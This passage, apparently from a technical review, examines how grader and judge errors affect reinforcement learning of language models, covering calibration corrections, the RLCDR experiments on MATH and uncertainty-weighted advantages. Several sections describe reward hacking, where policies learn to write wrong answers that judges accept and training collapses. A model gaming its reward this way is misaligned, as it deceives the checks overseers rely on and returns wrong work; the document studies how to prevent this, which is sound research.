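Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the apparent conflict to differences in the kind of error. Random errors shrink the useful part of the update without giving it a new direction. Zhang's weak tests rewarded some wrong programs as well as right ones, but the wrong programs had little in common that training could reinforce. A wrong answer key does more damage because it rewards a mistake the policy already makes instead of right answers. In Zhu and Kang's extreme case, no right answer received a reward.

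These differences also explain why J can mislead. According to Gupta and Joshi, Yan and colleagues found that judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level would only have slowed learning, so the judges must have wrongly favoured particular kinds of answer.

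### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

Egashira and colleagues added errors to a correct grader for arithmetic problems. False negatives mostly slowed learning, even when they were extremely common. When one grader rejected every right answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. But if a grader rejects every answer to a type of problem, the model learns nothing from those problems.

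Some of the false positives were far more harmful. When a feature of the answer earned a reward regardless of correctness, the outcome depended on how common the feature was at the start and on its conditional advantage:

> conditional advantage = average correct advantage of the answers that have the feature

The correct advantage is the one that an error-free grader would give. If its average over answers with the feature is positive, those answers tend to be better than the rest, and training usually reaches a plateau. The policy improves until nearly all its answers have the feature, after which they all get the same reward and learning stops. If the average is negative and the feature is common, training reinforces bad answers and accuracy collapses. Rare features with a negative average tended to disappear.

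The initial error rate did not reliably predict how training turned out. One grader accepted any number within a certain distance of the right answer, and accuracy plateaued. A second used the same distance but accepted numbers on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because training pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Egashira and colleagues also saw a run collapse completely after starting with very few false positives.

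This can also happen with real judges. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed when a yes-or-no judge supplied the reward, because the policies learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The runs differed only in their random choices, so whether a policy finds such an error depends partly on chance. A judge's accuracy before training offers limited protection. Huang and colleagues found that model-based graders were more accurate than rule checks on a fixed set of answers, but some were easier to exploit in training.

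Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct grader in every tenth training step meant most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using one in every second step.

Another approach, from Xu, He and colleagues, is to lower the probability of rejected answers and never directly reinforce accepted ones. On programming problems from CodeContests, where the available tests catch 91% of wrong programs, Qwen3-4B solved 50.5% of problems within 16 attempts after this training, compared with 43.8% after GRPO. On olympiad problems, with the model checking its own answers, the figures were 75.3% and 74.4%. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO was slightly ahead. The method has little to learn from when the grader catches only about a tenth of wrong answers.

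### Why a probability does not cure confident errors

A probability reward can soften an error if the judge is unsure about it. Suppose that all eight answers in a group are wrong and the judge gives seven of them a probability of 0.1. The table shows the advantage of the eighth answer, with verdicts thresholded at 0.5:

| Judge's probability for the eighth answer | Verdict, no division | Probability, no division | Verdict, GRPO | Probability, GRPO |
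|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.875 | +0.74 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 0.60 | +0.875 | +0.44 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 0.40 | 0 | +0.26 | 0 | +2.65 |

If advantages are not divided by the group's spread, using the judge's probability as the reward instead of its verdict halves the advantage of the answer scored 0.60, but reduces that of the answer scored 0.95 by only 15%. The probability is worse than the verdict for the answer scored 0.40, because the verdict would have rejected that answer along with the rest. GRPO does divide by the spread, which cancels the reductions for the other two answers.

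In the tests described earlier, judges made many errors with high confidence, for example on code. If the answer key is wrong, a reference-based judge can correctly match an answer to the key, with high confidence, and still reward a wrong answer.

Good calibration on average does not rule out such errors. Suppose that a judge scores 1,000 answers and is perfectly calibrated, but that 20 of the answers it scores 0.95 share a feature that always misleads it. All 20 are wrong. If training raises their number to 300 out of 1,000 and the other answers keep their proportions, the figures change as follows:

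| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 0.95 | 400 (380 right) | 571 (271 right) |
| Answers scored 0.30 | 600 (180 right) | 429 (129 right) |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 56% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.27 |

Training can raise the average reward while lowering accuracy. If the judge is calibrated before training, 5% of the answers it scores 0.95 are wrong. These wrong answers earn the same reward as the right ones, but they can spread faster if one habit earns that reward on every problem, since the policy must solve each problem to answer it correctly.

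Recalibrating the judge afterwards with a single curve would lower 0.95 to about 0.48 for the misleading answers and the 271 right ones alike.

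## Training with a judge that has been calibrated

A developer can also calibrate the judge before training begins. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the judge described earlier, trained policies on its probabilities, and recorded whether each answer was correct. They found no earlier work that had measured a judge's calibration on a policy's own answers during training.

### The method and the main runs

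Their method, reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards (RLCDR), rewards the policy with this reference-free judge's probability that the final answer is correct. If s is the probability averaged over both orders of the options, the Platt correction gives

> reward = σ(1.036 · logit(s) − 0.556)

They fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems, then kept both fixed throughout training. Four other models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku) wrote the answers, 36% of which were right.

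The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, drawn from 5,584 of the harder problems in the MATH training set. The runs used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, so the gap between two probabilities affects the size of the update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out this division improved results with noisy graded rewards but made little difference with sparse, error-free ones.

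Only the reward differed between runs. One run used a coin toss, because other researchers had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. Another used the verdict word of the original Qwen model, as in their earlier tests, with its own Platt correction fitted on the same 1,024 answers. All tests used reference answers:

| Reward | MATH500, average accuracy | MATH500, solved within four attempts | Average answer length, tokens |
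|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
| Verdict word | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| Their judge | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

The policy trained with the judge beat the coin-toss policy by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.1), so the gain depended on the judge's scores and not just on more training. It came within 0.1 points of the policy trained with the answer key (interval −1.8 to +1.5). On the hardest of the five levels in MATH500, its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. A reference-free judge can therefore replace an answer key on problems like these, at least when it is about sixteen times the size of the policy and can probably solve most of the problems itself.

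The runs do not show that calibration caused any of this, because both judges had a Platt correction and no policy was trained with an uncorrected judge. The two judges also differ in how well they rank answers, and the 1.3-point difference between their policies could be chance (p = 0.16). Halfway through training, the verdict-word policy was ahead, by 74.8% to 73.9%. When Agnihotri and Kapoor retested the other policy from that step, it scored 74.85%, so repeating a test can move a score by about a point. They trained one policy per reward, and their intervals account for chance in the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

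### Scores on the policy's own answers

Each judge scored 25,600 answers in the run that it supplied with rewards:

| | Their judge | Verdict word |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC, all answers together | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus share of right answers | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Right answer ranked first when only one of eight was right | 59.3% | 52.3% |

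Their judge had about half the calibration error of the verdict-word judge. Both judges mostly scored answers too low, and the gap between average score and accuracy did not grow during training. The policies had therefore not learned to inflate their scores, at least within 100 steps.

The Platt corrections may have caused some of this error. The correction for their judge lowers practically every score, and the lowered scores were too low on the policy's answers, so the uncorrected scores could have been closer to the truth. The verdict word's correction lowers scores near the top of the scale more, turning a raw 0.99 into 0.92, while the other correction turns it into 0.985. So the 0.141 partly measures how badly a correction transferred from one set of answers to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor do not report the calibration of the uncorrected scores during training, which would show whether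 the corrections helped.

The two errors may have had little effect on the training update, because any part of an error that is the same for all the answers in a group cancels out. The ranking of answers within a group matters more, and it was weaker than the pooled AUROC of 0.956 suggests. When a group contained a single right answer, the judge ranked a wrong answer above it about 40% of the time.

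Better ranking also could not help in 57% of the groups, because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor give this as the reason a clearly better judge produced a policy that was only slightly better, if at all.

### Hard problems

They then trained on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. Because an answer key gives no signal when all the answers are wrong, they added partial credit. The judge estimates which step contains the first error, and its probabilities give a progress score for a solution with n steps:

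> progress = P(no error) + Σₖ P(first error is in step k) · (k − 1) / n

This is the expected share of the solution that comes before the first error. In the run without an answer key, the reward combined it with the probability r that the final answer is right:

> step reward = r + (1 − r) · 0.5 · progress

Suppose a solution has four steps, and the judge assigns a 20% probability to "no error" and 80% to an error in step 3. The progress score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.6. If r is 0.2, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44.

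To check that the flagged steps were real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the untrained policy continue 800 failed solutions from just before the flagged step and from just after it. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it started before the step and 6.9% of the time when it started after it. When the step was chosen at random, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%.

They trained three policies for 50 steps each. One of them used the answer key for right answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones:

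| Reward | MATH500 after 25 steps | MATH500 after 50 steps | Hardest level after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Answer key | 75.0% | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Judge only, step reward | 72.3% | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key plus partial credit | 71.9% | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The judge-only policy scored 1.9 points higher than the untrained policy (interval 0.2 to 3.8). It scored 1.2 points lower than the answer-key policy (interval −0.5 to 2.9). That gap could be due to chance, but the judge-only policy also learned more slowly on the training problems. Adding partial credit to the answer key made no significant difference.

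Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the judge-only policy's shortfall on the judge's overconfidence. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. They also report an average reward of 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. With 17% right, the overall average would be 0.46, not 0.28, so these figures must be for the step reward, which includes partial credit, rather than the judge's probability.

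The average probabilities given to right and wrong answers can be estimated from the fitting data and the hard run. A Platt fit makes the average probability on its fitting data equal the share of right answers, which was 0.36. If right and wrong answers each received the same average probability in the hard run as in the fitting data, only averages of about 0.63 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones fit both sets.

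> 0.36 × 0.63 + 0.64 × 0.21 = 0.36
>
> 0.17 × 0.63 + 0.83 × 0.21 = 0.28

The reported step reward supports the estimate. Agnihotri and Kapoor had measured an average progress score of 0.51 on failed attempts, and 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5 × 0.51 gives 0.41, which matches the reported average for wrong answers. The margin was therefore about 0.42 for the probability and 0.32 for the step reward.

### Why one correction was too low and too high

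The same frozen correction gave scores that were too low on the full training set and too high on the hard problems. As with judge C on easy and hard problems, the judge itself need not have behaved differently. By Bayes' rule,

> logit P(right | score) = log [P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)] + logit(share of right answers)

The first term on the right depends on how the judge scores right and wrong answers, and the second depends on how often the policy succeeds. If only the share of right answers changes, every calibrated score has to move by the same amount on the logit scale. Going from 36% right to 17% right, that amount is −1.01. The last column of this table assumes that 70% are right, which is probably not far from the full training set, since the untrained policy solved 72% of MATH500:

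| Score calibrated where 36% are right | Calibrated score where 17% are right | Calibrated score where 70% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The judge's error on the full set was smaller than the last column implies. The judge also separated right from wrong answers better on that set than on the fitting data (AUROC 0.956 versus 0.877), so more of its scores were near 0 or 1, where the shift matters less. On the hard problems, its AUROC was 0.89, close to that on the fitting data, and the formula fits well.

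Agnihotri and Kapoor call recalibration on about a hundred labelled hard answers "the direct fix". Recalibration would fix the average score, but training with the judge would probably still work less well than training with the answer key. At a cut-off of 0.5, the judge marked only 65% of the right answers as right. Lowering every score would reduce that share and leave the ranking of answers within each group unchanged.

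Recalibration would change the relative size of the updates, though. According to the table's second column, the gap between scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would widen from 0.40 to 0.50. Problems on which the best answer scores only 0.5 would count for less, as with the earlier correction to the verdict word. Giving these problems less weight could help, because often all the answers to them are wrong. Testing this would take two training runs with the same judge, each using a different correction.

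### Keeping the correction up to date

On code, 100 labelled answers were enough to refit a correction that was better than the one from MATH in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. But 100 hard answers would include only about 17 right ones, so even if a developer refitted only the shift (the second Platt number), its margin of error would be at least 0.5, about half of the correction needed. Labels are also least available where a reference-free judge is most useful, because a developer with an answer key, as on MATH, can get labels from it but hardly needs the judge.

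Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same number, so it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and can't correct for a change in the share of right answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which compares corrections for combined scores from several judges, found that temperature scaling could not fix lopsided errors. It recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce and a more flexible curve when they are plentiful. Afrin and Shihab's results, however, favoured temperature scaling for transfer between kinds of task, so the safer choice depends on whether the developer has labels from the answers that the judge will score.

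*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also notes that one curve cannot suit every prompt and that the curve goes out of date as the policy improves. The first limit applies even within the hard set. If the policy never solves a problem, every positive score on that problem is too high, however well the curve fits the set as a whole.

The second limit was minor in these runs. With the answer key as the reward, the policy's accuracy on the hard training problems reached 23% in the last ten steps. Going from 17% to 23% requires a shift of only 0.38, much less than the 1.01 needed because the problems were harder than those in the fitting data. In longer runs, the policy's improvement could matter more, and the policy may also learn to write answers that the judge scores differently.

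To keep a reward model up to date, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it during the run on the original preference data, giving more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. This improved summaries and chat responses without new labels. But reweighting the original data cannot add answers that were missing from it.

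*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) collects new labels instead. It trains a model to propose experiments, with predicted results as the reward. Between stages of training, it runs some of the highest-rated proposals and adds their real results to the records that the predictor uses, so the predictor needs no retraining. Checking the highest-rated outputs is a good way to find errors that the policy has begun to exploit. But such a sample would have a weakness as data for a Platt fit, because it contains little information about answers with low scores.

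### Runs with a badly calibrated reward model

The experiment closest to a direct test of calibration comes from software engineering. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to read an agent's whole attempt at fixing a software issue and estimate, without running any tests, the probability that the fix works. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of issues solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards, one supported steady improvement, but training with the other collapsed. The model that led to the collapse had three times the calibration error, but its AUROC was also 0.095 lower.

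In a later comparison, Shum and colleagues trained one policy with their final reward model and another with what they call a poorly calibrated one. The first policy scored 31.3% on Terminal-Bench and the second scored 15.0%. The second was also far behind on three other tests. However, the poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUROC and was trained on 5,000 attempts from a single source, whereas the final model was trained on about 100,000 from several sources. The comparison therefore shows that a bad reward model does harm, but it does not isolate the effect of calibration.

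Shum and colleagues also offer a proof that a calibrated reward model gives an unbiased training update. The proof assumes that an answer's score contains everything about the answer that matters to the update, and judge A from the earlier examples is a counterexample.

One of their preliminary experiments comes closer to separating calibration from ranking. They trained five reward models on the same amount of data but with different ratios of successful to failed attempts, and tested them on attempts by two coding agents:

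| Successes : failures in training data | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: AUROC | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: ECE | Qwen3-Coder-Max: AUROC | Qwen3-Coder-Max: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1 : 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

AUROC hardly changed, but ECE rose more than fourfold from the first row to the last. Most of this pattern follows from Bayes' rule. A reward model that has learned mainly from failures gives scores that are too low for agents that often succeed, and the error should be larger for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the issues, than for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6%. Training policies with the reward models in the first and last rows would have been a much cleaner test of calibration, but the published training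 runs don't include that comparison.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) varied only calibration, though not the calibration of probabilities. Its reward depends on how fast a program runs, and a linear correction adjusts stored reference measurements to current conditions. Training Qwen2.5-7B with eight versions of this correction gave nearly the same results each time. The versions covered only the range of corrections the researchers had seen in practice, so the experiment shows that training tolerated small errors of scale, but not what happens when a judge is confident in wrong answers.

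### Smaller updates where the reward is uncertain

A calibrated probability of 0.5 says that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, but not how far to trust the estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a process reward model to output a second number, κ, for the reliability of its estimate μ of the chance of success. The standard deviation of the estimate is then

> √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

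With μ at 0.7, this is 0.14 if κ is 9 and 0.05 if κ is 99. The model learns μ and κ from how many of 16 continuations succeeded. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over standard process reward models when used to pick the best of 16 answers, with a penalty for steps whose estimates were unreliable. The experiments did not use it to train a policy.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose using such uncertainty in GRPO. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they calibrate the ranges on held-out data so that about 90% contain the true value. The width of a range gives an estimate nᵢ of the noise in score rᵢ. They subtract the average of nᵢ² from the variance of the group's scores to estimate how much of that variance is real, and call the result V. The advantage becomes

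> Aᵢ = V / (V + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − mean) / √V

If the scores in a group differ by no more than their noise, V is close to zero and so are all the advantages. This would prevent GRPO from magnifying meaningless differences between nearly equal scores.

The new formula does not correct the group's mean, however. Pan and colleagues give the example of four answers to a request for a brief tip, where a wordy answer mistakenly scores 20, a good one scores 8, and the mean is 9. GRPO gives these two answers advantages of +1.66 and −0.15. If the noise is 10 for the wordy answer and 1 for the others, the new formula cuts the wordy answer's advantage to +0.40, but the good answer's falls to −0.22 because the wordy answer still raises the mean. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain scores would avoid this.

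The reported experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings when it is most certain, although the abstract mentions less reward hacking and better-aligned policies. Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation in training to future work. They also warn that their ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data, a problem that also affected the frozen Platt correction. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) cites a related method by Singha that gave less weight to unreliable rewards, which reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

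Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies with a method of this kind. They ask how small a change to the reward model's last layer would turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, or the reverse. With h for the reward model's activations on the answer and h̄ for their average over the group, that smallest change is

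> Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the size of the change needed to reverse the advantage's sign. An advantage with a large Δ stays almost the same, one with a smaller Δ shrinks, and one with Δ below ε changes sign. The method needs no labels and adds almost no computing time.

The experiments used Dr. GRPO to train small models to write summaries and answer chat prompts. A stronger model judged how often each policy's response beat a reference response:

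| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | With smaller uncertain updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The figures are averages of three runs. The method helped most where ordinary training did badly. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers fell towards 50% with ordinary training but stayed around 60% with the new method. Penalizing disagreement among three smaller reward models, another way of using uncertainty, did worse than ordinary training there and ended at 6.1%.

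Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the same win rate they report, so all the trained policies may look somewhat better than they would with independently chosen settings. The method also did not replace the KL penalty, since training on summaries collapsed with or without the method when the penalty was very weak. The method measures how easily an advantage would change sign, not how often answers with a given score are right, so it addresses a different weakness from miscalibration. If a reward model firmly prefers a wrong answer, Δ can be large, and the mistaken update stays almost as strong as it would be without the method.
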